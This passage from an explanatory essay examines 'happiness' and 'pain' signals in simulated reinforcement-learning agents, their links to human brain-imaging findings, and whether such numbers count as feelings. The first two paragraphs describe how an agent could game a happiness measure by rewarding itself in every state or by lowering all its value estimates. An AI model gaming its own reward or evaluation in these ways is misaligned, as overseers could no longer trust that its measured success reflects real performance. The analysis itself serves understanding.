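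The argument has two gaps. Suppose an agent with a weight of 0.1 on value gives itself a reward of 1 in every state. With a discount factor of 0.99, its true and estimated values both reach 100. The surprise is gone, but the mixture is still worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, as much as if the agent had mastered a goal and stayed there forever. (Gershman's agents can reward themselves in only one goal state at a time, which rules out this trick.)

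The other gap is harder to close. If the agent lowers all its estimates by 10, the mixture rises by 0.9 × 10 = 9. The differences between the estimates stay the same, so the agent makes the same choices and loses no value. Ordinary learning would gradually correct the estimates, but an agent that could lower them once could presumably do it again. The mixture is therefore hard to game only if the agent can't edit its estimates directly.

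An agent might also control its aspiration level. Dubey and colleagues suggest that a separate controller could keep an agent happy once it performs well enough. For instance, if the controller lowered the level from 0.95 to 0 after the agent had settled on the food, each meal would give a subjective reward of 1 instead of 0.05. But if the food then moved, the agent would be as slow to leave the old location as the Objective agent, so the controller would have to detect the change and raise the level again.

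### Reward numbers and feelings

Even in people, a prediction error is not the same as a feeling. Rutledge and colleagues scanned participants' brains during the experiment and found that activity in the ventral striatum during the choices and outcomes was related to how happy people later said they were. When the happiness question appeared, the answer was related to activity in the right anterior insula but not in the ventral striatum. They also found no significant evidence that activity in the striatum mediated the effect of events on happiness, but they had usable scans from only 24 people and could easily have missed such an effect.

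Simulated agents don't report how they feel, so researchers can't test a formula against their answers as they can with people. "Happiness" and "pain" are researchers' names for numbers in a program. Dubey and colleagues call their definition "very simple" and acknowledge that it blurs the distinction between liking and wanting. Petrowski and Gašić say that their pain models don't represent clinical pain. Daswani and Leike set consciousness aside as a separate problem whose solution might show which agents' happiness matters.

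A researcher would need two things to call one of these numbers a feeling: a reason to think the agent has experiences, and evidence that the number reflects how good or bad those experiences are. Behaviour alone can't show this, because a Compare agent and an ordinary Q-learner with matching starting values behave identically but receive different rewards.
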